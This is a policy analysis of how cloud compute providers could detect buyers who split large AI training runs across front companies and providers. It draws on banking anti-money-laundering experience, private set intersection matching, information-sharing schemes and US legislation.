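Reviewing linked accounts together would give the provider 84 cases to review instead of 289 accounts, if the innocent accounts come in groups of three and each buyer's flagged accounts form one cluster. But only two of the 84 cases would be correctly flagged, and a reviewer who has cleared 40 in a row may check the next one less carefully. Redhead (2021), a former head of strategic intelligence at HSBC's financial crime division, found in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* that reviewers can become less sensitive to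 risk as the work becomes routine. A former bank investigator told Redhead that first-level alert review was "like drinking from a fire hose".

### One mistake in 100,000 pairs

Even a very precise matching rule can wrongly link 5% of customers. A group of 5,000 customers contains about 12.5 million pairs. If the rule wrongly links only one pair in 100,000, it creates 125 false links involving nearly 250 customers.

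False links grow faster than the customer list, because doubling the number of customers quadruples the number of pairs. At 10,000 customers, the same rule creates 500 false links and affects almost 10% of customers. At 100,000, it creates 50,000 false links, an average of one per customer because each link involves two customers. At about that density, random links begin to join unrelated customers into one enormous cluster.

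These errors will affect some nationalities more than others. Many distinct Chinese names become identical when written in Latin letters, and some countries have far fewer common surnames than others. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 customers have directors with such names, and the rule is ten times as likely to confuse two of these customers as any other pair. About 9% of them would have at least one false link, compared with 5% of the other customers. The provider would flag one nationality almost twice as often as the others, even with no rule about nationality.

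### What banks have found

Banks have much more experience with false alerts than compute providers do. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 US banks, has one of the best published counts. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that tracked whether law enforcement followed up on their reports, the median follow-up rate was 4%. Together, these figures suggest very roughly that law enforcement followed up on one alert in 600.

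The institute represents large banks, which would like lighter reporting duties, but the counts come from the banks' own records. One report can cover several alerts, so the share of alerts with some basis is probably higher than one in 25. At banks that sorted their alerts by type, 18% of alerts concerned structuring, the closest parallel to a split-up compute purchase. Of the resulting reports, 3,545 led to inquiries.

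Depending on the crime, 16–40% of FBI investigations in fiscal year 2024 were linked to reports of suspicious activity or large cash transactions, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Defenders of the system can cite these figures, but most reports could still have gone unused. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million cash reports that year, so a small fraction of them could account for all the FBI's links.

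The results also vary widely by type of business. EY (2018) surveyed compliance leaders at banks, mostly about their European operations, and found that 14% of alerts in retail banking ended in a report, compared with 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in financial markets. A compute provider's business customers are probably more like corporate banking customers than retail ones. In corporate banking, more alerts were caused by data errors than ended in a report, and data errors could also be a problem for anyone matching company records from 30 countries.

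### Where "90% to 95%" comes from

The most commonly quoted figure is that 90–95% of alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on a software vendor's website, credits it to a report by the consultancy PwC. The PwC paper whose estimate Redhead cites is from September 2010. If Furst meant the same paper, the figure is about 16 years old.

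Writers have since applied the figure to different things. In 2026 Sayari, which sells ownership data, gave 90–95% as the error rate of tools that match names. A European banking official quoted by AML Intelligence said that 90% of suspicious activity reports were false positives. That would be a much worse failure, because a person has already reviewed each report.

The old figure still seems about right for alerts. Redhead's review of industry estimates, supplemented by 63 interviews, found that roughly 70–95% of alerts are false. The American count implies about 96% if each report came from one alert. Data from a real bank, described below, gave over 97%.

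"False" here means only that an investigator closed the alert, as with the "innocent" labels in the research datasets. A bank rarely learns whether closing it was right, because launderers "don't leave a calling card", as one specialist told Redhead.

Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50–60% of alerts raised by bank staff lead to a report, compared with 2–10% of automated alerts. Front-office staff have checked whether the activity makes sense for that customer before raising an alert. This is encouraging for compute providers, because their largest customers usually have an account manager who knows what they say they are building.

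### How much networks reduce the errors

*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of network information on a real bank's alerts. The data covered about half a million alerted transfers between 400,000 accounts. A program ranked the alerts so that the bank could discard the least suspicious. Eddin and several co-authors worked for Feedzai, which sells such systems, but they published their method and its weaknesses.

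When set to discard 80% of the false alerts, the program kept close to 80% of the true ones using only each account's own transfers. Adding the number of accounts that each account and its neighbors dealt with raised this share by 11.6 percentage points. Also adding each account's distance from known suspects brought the total gain to 15.5 points.

The distance measure helped less once the test allowed for the time investigators take to reach their conclusions. When the measure was used without the neighbor counts, its gain fell from 13.4 points with no delay to at most 6.4 with a seven-day delay. With that delay, adding it to the neighbor counts no longer improved the results. A compute provider might take months to confirm that a customer is a front, so links to known offenders would probably be of little help.

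If 3,000 of 100,000 alerts are justified, discarding 80% of the false alerts still leaves 19,400 of them. Without network information, the program also keeps about 2,400 true alerts, so 11% of the remaining alerts are right. With the neighbor counts, it keeps about 2,750 true alerts, and 12% are right. The network information cuts the missed cases from around 600 to 250, a large gain, but about seven in eight of the remaining alerts are still wrong.

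As in most such research, these links were payments, not shared owners, so a provider can't assume the same gain from an ownership graph.

Larger claims need more caution. The Bank for International Settlements' *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that analyzing institutions' data together detected three times as much money laundering, with up to 80% fewer false positives. It used synthetic data with laundering patterns built in. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) also found more malicious accounts with fewer flags by combining signals across banks, but one of its scores for suspicious links made the results worse when used alone.

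Sayari's *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026) claims a 70% reduction in false positives among the company's clients. That figure means little without the number of true cases missed, since a system that never raised an alert would have no false positives. If a product removed 70% of the false alerts in the example and no true ones, 36% of the remaining alerts would be correct. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but a provider should test the product on its own customers before believing the claim.

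### Is a false alarm cheap?

Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few companies can afford a frontier training run, and they assume the cost of each false alarm is "not too high". Their method only marks a flagged customer as "to-be-inspected" and does not automatically cut off its chips.

Heim and colleagues likewise expect little harm to competition, because oversight would cover only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But to catch accounts of just under $5 million, a provider has to question honest customers of the same size, which have much smaller legal departments than those large customers.

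Reviewing the flagged accounts would add little to a large provider's own workload. A Bank Policy Institute survey, described by Consumer Finance Monitor, found that a bank needs 21.41 hours on average to complete one suspicious activity report. At that rate, reviewing all 289 flagged accounts would take about 6,200 hours, or three people's work for a year.

A flagged customer can lose much more. If it rents 1,000 H100s at $48,000 a day and the provider keeps charging during a two-week suspension, it loses $672,000. Even if the provider stops charging, a start-up may miss a product launch or lose its place in the queue for scarce chips. Honest customers may also move to a provider that asks fewer questions.

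A provider that fears a penalty may close a customer's account, which can be cheaper than an investigation if the customer is small. Compute providers could easily avoid companies with Chinese owners instead of checking them, much as formation agents seemed to do with risky-looking customers. The American export rule makes this more likely because it gives providers a legal reason to worry about a parent company in China and no reward for clearing an innocent customer.

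To prove that it isn't a front, a company may also have to tell its compute provider who its investors are and what it is training. That provider may be a competitor, since several of the largest ones develop their own AI models. Information passed to a government can spread further. Authorized users searched the US database of financial reports 63.9 million times in one year, according to an official figure cited by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that argues such searches should require a warrant.

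Seferis and Fist are right if an inspection means a few hours with records that the provider already holds. In the example, finding each hidden account would be well worth six unnecessary desk reviews, but six unnecessary suspensions would be very hard to justify, at least for a run that poses no immediate danger.

Incentives will probably push providers to report too much. In banking, Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* describes many suspicious activity reports based largely on cash activity, a crossed threshold, or unusual but lawful behavior. A specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to increase the number of reports without necessarily improving them. A compute regulator that punished only missed cases would encourage the same over-reporting.

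### Screening only large customers

Setting a minimum size for screening helps a great deal, provided that the hidden accounts are above it. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 customers have at least 500 H100s, including all 60 hidden accounts, and only 40 customers have at least 2,000:

| Who gets screened | Innocent customers flagged | Hidden accounts caught | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
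| All 5,000 customers | 247 | 42 | 15% |
| The 300 with at least 500 chips | 12 | 42 | 78% |
| The same 300, with 20% of innocent customers flagged | 48 | 42 | 47% |
| The 40 with at least 2,000 chips | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The third row allows for large customers being more likely than small ones to belong to corporate groups or share investors. Even so, the result is three times as good as screening everyone. The 300 customers form fewer than 45,000 pairs, so a matching rule that wrongly links one pair in 100,000 would probably produce no false links.

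The minimum in the last row is too high. Almost no innocent customers are flagged, but both buyers are also very unlikely to be flagged. A buyer who learns of the 500-chip minimum can also respond by using 59 accounts with 499 chips each instead of 30 larger ones. The extra accounts give the buyer more chances to make a mistake but add little to the cost.

Seferis and Fist's claim that there are few customers is therefore reasonable if the minimum is several hundred chips. It fits less well with their own limit of 10^24 operations for a job that is "potentially training", because a customer with 100 H100s would reach that limit in a single job lasting about ten months.

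Bank regulators face the same choice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cites an official analysis which found that doubling two reporting thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018, but suspicious activity reports by only 21%. Raising the minimum does more to reduce reports triggered by size alone than those that also depend on someone's suspicion.

### What to do with a flagged customer

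A provider can match its response to the probability that an alert is correct. After the first test, that probability is 15%, so a reviewer should look only at records already on file, and the customer loses nothing. After the second test, it is 60%, and the provider can reasonably call the customer and ask for documents while the chips keep running.

Suppose these conversations clear 80% of the remaining innocent customers and mistakenly clear 10% of the remaining hidden accounts. That leaves 34 hidden accounts and five innocent ones, so 87% of the remaining alerts are correct. Only these customers would face suspension, perhaps after a warning and a ban on adding more chips. The provider would have questioned 25 innocent customers and suspended five, instead of suspending 247. It would have missed 26 hidden accounts, or more if the nominees who keep the best paperwork are also the best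 at answering questions.

Customers can't correct a mistake unless they know why they are being questioned. Banks in the United States aren't allowed to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report, because a warning would help a criminal. A compute provider also has to avoid warning hidden buyers, and it shouldn't reveal one customer's business to another. But it can ask whether Maeve Keane has any connection with other companies that rent chips, without naming Brightwater Genomics. An honest customer can answer that, and a hidden buyer learns only which link to avoid next time.

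Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear any appeal quickly, because each day of delay harms the customer. If the customer is afraid to show a confidential project to a provider that also builds AI models, an outside auditor could examine the documents and tell the provider only whether they support the customer's explanation.

The test will flag cleared customers again the next year unless the provider records that it cleared them, because most of their directors and investors will be the same. If errors are instead independent from one year to the next, a test that wrongly flags 5% of customers each year will have flagged about 23% of them at least once after five years.

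If the two Linds turn out to be different men, the provider should delete the link and keep only a note that the records don't match. If the link is real but harmless, like the law-firm representative whom Cedar and Dogwood share, the provider can keep the link and its innocent explanation on file, but should delete both after a fixed time, such as a year after the rental ends. If the provider has already passed its suspicion to a regulator or another provider, it has to send them the correction.

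## Matching customers across providers

A provider has a strong reason to discuss its suspicions with a competitor, because the same buyer may be renting from both. The buyer in the 30-account example could open three accounts at each of ten providers. Each provider would then supply 3,000 H100s, which perform about 10^25 operations in 100 days, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reaches 50% and then 80% of the threshold, so this buyer would trigger neither warning, even at a provider that correctly linked the three accounts.

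A limit on speed works better. At 40% of their peak speed, 3,000 H100s perform about 1.19 × 10^18 operations per second, slightly more than the limit of 1.06 × 10^18 calculated earlier from Seferis and Fist's proposal. But the provider must link the three accounts to detect this, and the buyer can stay under the limit by using twelve providers instead of ten.

The buyer can also spread the companies so that no provider can link its customers through a shared owner. Suppose three nominees each own ten of the companies, and each nominee places one company with every provider. Every provider then has three customers with three different owners.

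| Customers compared | Largest cluster | H100s | Operations in 100 days | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's | 1 account | 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^17 |
| All ten providers' | 10 accounts | 10,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^18 |
| All ten providers', with the three nominees also linked | 30 accounts | 30,000 | 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^19 |

A combined graph would show three clusters, each running at nearly four times the speed limit. The total would exceed 10^26 operations only if the nominees were also linked.

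A single provider could find some of these links on its own. If it looks up a large customer's owner in a company register, it may find that the same owner has nine other new computing companies. It won't know whether those companies also rent chips, but the pattern would be a good reason to ask. This works only if the register is open and searchable by owner.

### Alerts, a central body or encrypted matching

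The simplest arrangement is for providers to exchange alerts. A provider that becomes suspicious of Larkfield Analytics could ask the other nine whether they also have Larkfield or Maeve Keane on file. This requires sharing little information, but a provider has to become suspicious first, and each of the 30 accounts looks like an ordinary medium-sized customer. Alerts do make each discovery more useful, because a provider that exposes one front could tell the other nine which payment route and names to look for. If each account has a 5% chance of exposure, the invented figure used earlier, there is a 79% chance that at least one provider exposes a front.

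A central body could look for split purchases without starting from a suspicion. Providers would send it the records and chip usage of their large customers, and it would match the names, build one graph and add up the compute. It could also follow chains that no two providers could see in full between them. For example, Alder might share an owner with a customer of a second provider, which shares a director with a customer of a third. However, the central body would hold a list of who is renting large amounts of compute and from whom. Hackers would want that list, and government agencies might want it for other purposes.

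Encrypted matching lets two providers find the identifiers they have in common without showing each other the rest.

| | Alerts | Central body | Encrypted matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a suspicion first | Yes | No | No |
| Who sees innocent customers' details | Other providers, for customers wrongly suspected | The central body, for all large customers | Other providers, for customers who match |
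| Copes with different spellings | Usually, because a person reads the alert | Yes, if it has enough details | Poorly |
| Follows chains across providers | Slowly | Yes | Only with further rounds of matching |
| Adds up a buyer's compute | Case by case | Yes | Only with an extended method |

Comparing more customers produces more false links. Ten providers with 300 large customers each have about 450,000 pairs within their own lists and about four million pairs across them. A rule that wrongly links one pair in 100,000 would create about four false links within providers and 40 across them, which reviewers could handle. If each provider included all 5,000 of its customers, the same rule would create more than 11,000 false links across providers. Sharing should therefore begin with large customers, for the sake of both reviewers and customers.

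### How private set intersection works

The usual method for encrypted matching is private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggest for sharing information about customers. Hashing names without a secret key is too weak. A hash function turns a name into a fixed string that nobody can directly reverse, but a provider could identify a competitor's customers by hashing every name in a public company register and comparing the results with the competitor's list.

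In one common version, providers A and B do the following:

1. They write every identifier in an agreed format and use the same hash function to turn it into a number, h.
2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, a, and keeps only the remainder after division by an agreed prime number. It sends these remainders to B.
3. B raises them to its own secret power, b, takes remainders again, and returns them in the same order. It also sends A its own customers' numbers raised to the power b.
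4. A raises B's numbers to the power a and compares the two lists.

The comparison works because the order of the keys makes no difference:

(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

In a small example, the prime is 23, the keys are a = 4 and b = 7, and Ines Ortega's name hashes to 3. A calculates 3^4 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23, and B then calculates 12^7, which leaves 16. For its own record of Ortega, B calculates 3^7, which leaves 2, and A then calculates 2^4 = 16. Both results are 16, so A knows that Ortega is on both lists. Another owner's name on B's list hashes to 13, and the same steps turn it into 6, which matches nothing. Anyone could guess keys this small, so real systems use far larger numbers or an equivalent method based on elliptic curves.

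A provider can still lie about its own list despite the encryption. Provider A could enter the name of every AI company it has heard of and learn which ones rent from provider B. An auditor could check entries against billing records, and the scheme could cap the number of entries.

Finding a common owner also doesn't show how much compute that owner rents. An extension called private intersection-sum adds up figures attached to the matching entries. Google developed a version to measure total spending by people who had seen an advertisement. The total hides each person's figure when thousands of entries match, but if Ortega is the only match, the total is her usage.

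With ten providers, each of the 45 pairs would have to run the protocol. Standard versions for larger groups report only the identifiers that appear on every list, so a buyer could avoid detection by not using one of the providers. Detecting split purchases requires finding identifiers that appear on at least two lists, which is a harder calculation.

### Spelling differences and owners missing from the files

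Exact matching is a serious weakness here. "Ines Ortega" and "Inés Ortega" produce unrelated numbers, so comparing the numbers doesn't reveal that the names are similar. Providers can agree to remove accents, capitals and punctuation, but that won't help with Kean and Keane, or with a Chinese surname spelled Wang in one passport and Wong in another.

Encrypting the three-letter pieces used earlier to compare misspelled names isn't safe by itself. The English alphabet has only 17,576 three-letter combinations, so a provider could enter all of them and work out much of the other provider's list. It would be better to enter several identifiers for each person, such as the full name with date of birth, the surname and first initial with date of birth, and the passport number. A match on any of these would count, although this would also produce more coincidental matches.

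The method suits bank account and phone numbers better, because they have one correct form. A buyer who pays two providers from one account would produce an exact match even if every name were different. But a buyer on this scale has the resources to use separate accounts.

The more damaging problem is that neither provider may have the shared owner on file. Provider A's records for Larkfield might name only Keane, while provider B's records for another front company name only a director in Cyprus. If the founder who controls both companies appears only in a Cypriot register, neither provider's list includes his name, and the encrypted comparison correctly finds no match.

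Each provider would therefore have to trace its large customers' owners before matching, and all providers would need to use the same ownership rule. Otherwise, a provider using the control rule would list someone who holds 51% at each of three levels, while a provider that multiplies the stakes and applies a 25% threshold would not. Providers should also leave out formation agents' addresses, which would produce many false matches.

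A central registry could do much of this work once for all providers by giving each controlling owner a code that providers could match exactly. Companies House could do this if it shared its own codes. The registry would still have to identify the real owner, so a well-prepared nominee would defeat it too.

### What financial firms may share

Banks have the same problem, because a launderer can use several of them and each sees only part of the money. Governments have tried several legal arrangements to let banks share information.

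| Arrangement | Members | Legal basis | What members can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b), United States | Registered financial institutions and their associations | USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 | Information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing |
| COSMIC, Singapore | Six large banks at its launch in April 2024 | A 2023 amendment to the Financial Services and Markets Act | Details of business customers with enough warning signs |
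| Transactie Monitoring Nederland | Five Dutch banks, from 2020 | Existing law, with a bill planned to allow more | Business customers' payments, with codes in place of names |
| Sharing partnerships, European Union | Firms with anti-money-laundering duties, and some public authorities | Article 75 of the 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, from July 2027 | Mainly information about higher-risk customers |

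Section 314(b) mainly protects a bank from liability for telling other institutions about a suspicious customer, as long as the bank and those institutions are registered with the Treasury's FinCEN. FinCEN explained in 2020 that a bank can share information without having proof or identifying a specific underlying crime. Registered institutions must keep the information secure and may not reveal whether they have filed a suspicious activity report. Sharing is voluntary, so a bank that asks about a customer has no right to an answer.

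Singapore's platform, COSMIC, is more structured. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which runs it, at first limited it to three risks in commercial banking: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank can request information, provide it unasked, or place a customer on a shared watchlist, and each step requires stronger warning signs than the one before. The misuse of companies resembles the problem of split-up compute purchases, but a purchase split among 30 companies that each behave normally might never produce enough warning signs for any provider to send a request.

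Through COSMIC, one bank's mistake about a customer can spread to five others. Singapore therefore expects each bank to make its own assessment and let the customer explain before it closes an account. A compute scheme would need the same safeguards because of the harm a wrongful suspension can cause.

The Dutch banks went furthest toward searching without prior suspicion. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland to look for patterns in their combined payments that no single bank could see. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority warned that a government bill to expand joint monitoring would lead to mass surveillance. The EU's 2024 regulation was then too restrictive to allow monitoring on that scale, and Transactie Monitoring Nederland announced the same year that it would stop.

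Replacing names with codes didn't save the Dutch project, because critics objected to searching the payments of so many innocent customers in the first place. Encrypted matching of compute customers could meet the same objection, but the objection would be weaker because the matching would cover perhaps 3,000 large customers and leave out almost all private individuals.

Under the new European rules, members of a partnership must notify their supervisors and assess the effect on people's privacy before they start. They can share information about higher-risk customers and about customers whose risk they can't judge without more information. A member may not rely on the partnership's information alone when deciding what to do about a customer. These rules could serve as a model for compute if a legislature treated every rental above a certain size as higher risk. The rules don't apply until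 2027, so they have no results yet.

There is better documentation of who joined the schemes that have operated than of how many launderers they caught. The most impressive figures for joint analysis, from the Bank for International Settlements' Project Aurora, come from synthetic data. The case for sharing therefore depends largely on the sound argument that nobody can add up ten partial totals without bringing them together somehow.

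### Antitrust and data protection

Compute providers can't simply join these schemes, which cover banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties. The schemes' legal protections also concern suspected crime, but a company that splits an order among providers may not be breaking any law. A compute scheme would need a law defining what providers should look for.

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed an information-sharing mechanism and identified American antitrust law as an obstacle. They found some encouragement in an earlier statement by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They wanted both agencies to help the Commerce Department publish guidance for compute, and suggested legislation as an alternative.

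Cybersecurity is an imperfect precedent because a cyber alert usually describes an attack, such as a malicious file or the internet address it came from, while a compute alert would identify a paying customer and perhaps the size of its order. Competitors could use that information to pursue the customer. An independent body could reduce this problem by doing the matching itself and telling providers only which of their own customers need review. The system should exclude prices. Each provider should decide for itself whether to keep a customer, because an agreement among competitors to refuse one could count as a boycott.

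European data protection law also protects the names and birth dates of companies' directors and owners, though not information about companies as such. Encrypting a name doesn't remove this protection while the provider can still tell whose name it is. The provider therefore needs a legal ground for the matching, and thinking it might be useful isn't enough. A statutory duty to do the matching, limited to large rentals and with short retention periods, would give the provider a much firmer legal ground.

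### The Cloud Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, addresses the narrower problem of reports from providers to the US government. Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced the bill on June 26, 2026, and it was introduced on June 30. It is still pending and will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

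Current law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). A provider therefore takes a legal risk if it reports suspected misuse by a customer associated with a US adversary. Gottheimer and Moolenaar's bill would let providers report such misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily.

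In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says the bill will "require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying users' identities. That doesn't match the voluntary reporting his co-sponsor's office describes, or the bill's official title, which refers only to "exceptions for notifications" to the government about specified foreign entities.

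A separate Gottheimer draft from January, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have the Commerce Department require American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. A provider would have to pass the verification to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency if an entity associated with a specified foreign entity was using the service. The draft doesn't require providers to compare their customers with those of other providers.

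Under the Cloud Security Act, the Commerce Department could become a limited central body for matching customers. If three providers each reported a customer with the same director, an official could notice the connection. But the reports would cover only customers whom a provider already suspected of links to an adversary. A front company that appeared to be Irish and paid on time would probably never be reported, and neither would a British or American developer.

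The bill also changes little about sharing between providers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main federal law on disclosing customers' records, restricts disclosure to the government more than disclosure to anyone else. It allows a provider to give a private party records other than the content of communications. Contracts, antitrust law and foreign privacy law are therefore more likely than the Act to prevent American providers from matching customer names with each other.

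Banking history gives reason to doubt that providers would report much voluntarily. Egan and Heim recount that regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, and to more evasion by customers. A compute provider with no legal duty to report and a $5 million customer to lose has even less reason to report than those banks did.

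The November 2026 export rule creates duties, but Morrison Foerster explains that it counts compute only within one data center or a linked set of data centers. The rule therefore gives unconnected providers little reason to cooperate.

### Customers behind a reseller

Matching across providers also fails if the providers never learn the buyer's name. Suppose the buyer rents through ten resellers, each of which has an account with a different large provider. The providers enter the resellers' names and owners in the matching system, so Larkfield appears only in a reseller's own files.

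If the buyer uses one reseller that rents from all ten providers, the system will find a match at all of them. But reviewers will recognize the reseller as a legitimate business and may add it to the list of names to ignore, which would make the buyer even harder to detect.

Egan and Heim's possible requirements include investigating the details of those who sublet compute "where relevant". For this to work in a shared system, resellers would have to join it, enter their own large customers, and record which wholesale account supplies each one. Without that record, the system would count the same 1,000 chips once for the reseller and again for Larkfield. Large providers could write these conditions into their contracts and require any further reseller in the chain to accept them too.

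The export rule may already encourage operators to count the customer behind a reseller, because it covers compute supplied "to or for" companies with a parent in a listed country. The word "for" could plausibly include a Chinese company renting through a Singaporean reseller. An operator that knew about the arrangement would take a considerable risk by counting only the reseller.

Some resellers will hide what they do. Egan and Heim suggest a government might search the dark web for offers of large amounts of compute. A wholesale provider could also look for customers whose usage doesn't fit their stated business, such as a small design firm running a thousand chips around the clock for clients it won't name.

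### Providers that don't take part

A buyer can also use providers outside the scheme. If seven of the ten providers join, they supply 21 of the 30 accounts. Even with perfect matching, they would then see only about 7.2 × 10^25 operations over the 100 days, which is below the threshold.

The speed limit is again more useful. Those 21 accounts together run at nearly eight times the limit, so the seven members would still catch the buyer if they found that the accounts share an owner. To stay under the limit, the buyer could get only about 2,600 H100s from members and would have to find more than 26,000 elsewhere. A scheme can therefore work without every provider if its members hold most of the available chips.

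Egan and Heim cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run by 2023 standards. American technology leaders owned most of them, although only a minority held AI chips. A scheme limited to American providers would therefore have covered a lot of capacity. But they warned that it could drive customers who value privacy to countries with weaker rules, and they wanted international partners to adopt similar requirements.

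The proposal relies on the supply of American chips to pressure providers into participating. The Commerce Department could, for example, make participation a condition of an export license, so that a new data center in Malaysia would have to register its large customers before receiving its hardware. The department would have much less influence over providers that already have their chips, and hardly any over those that use Chinese ones.
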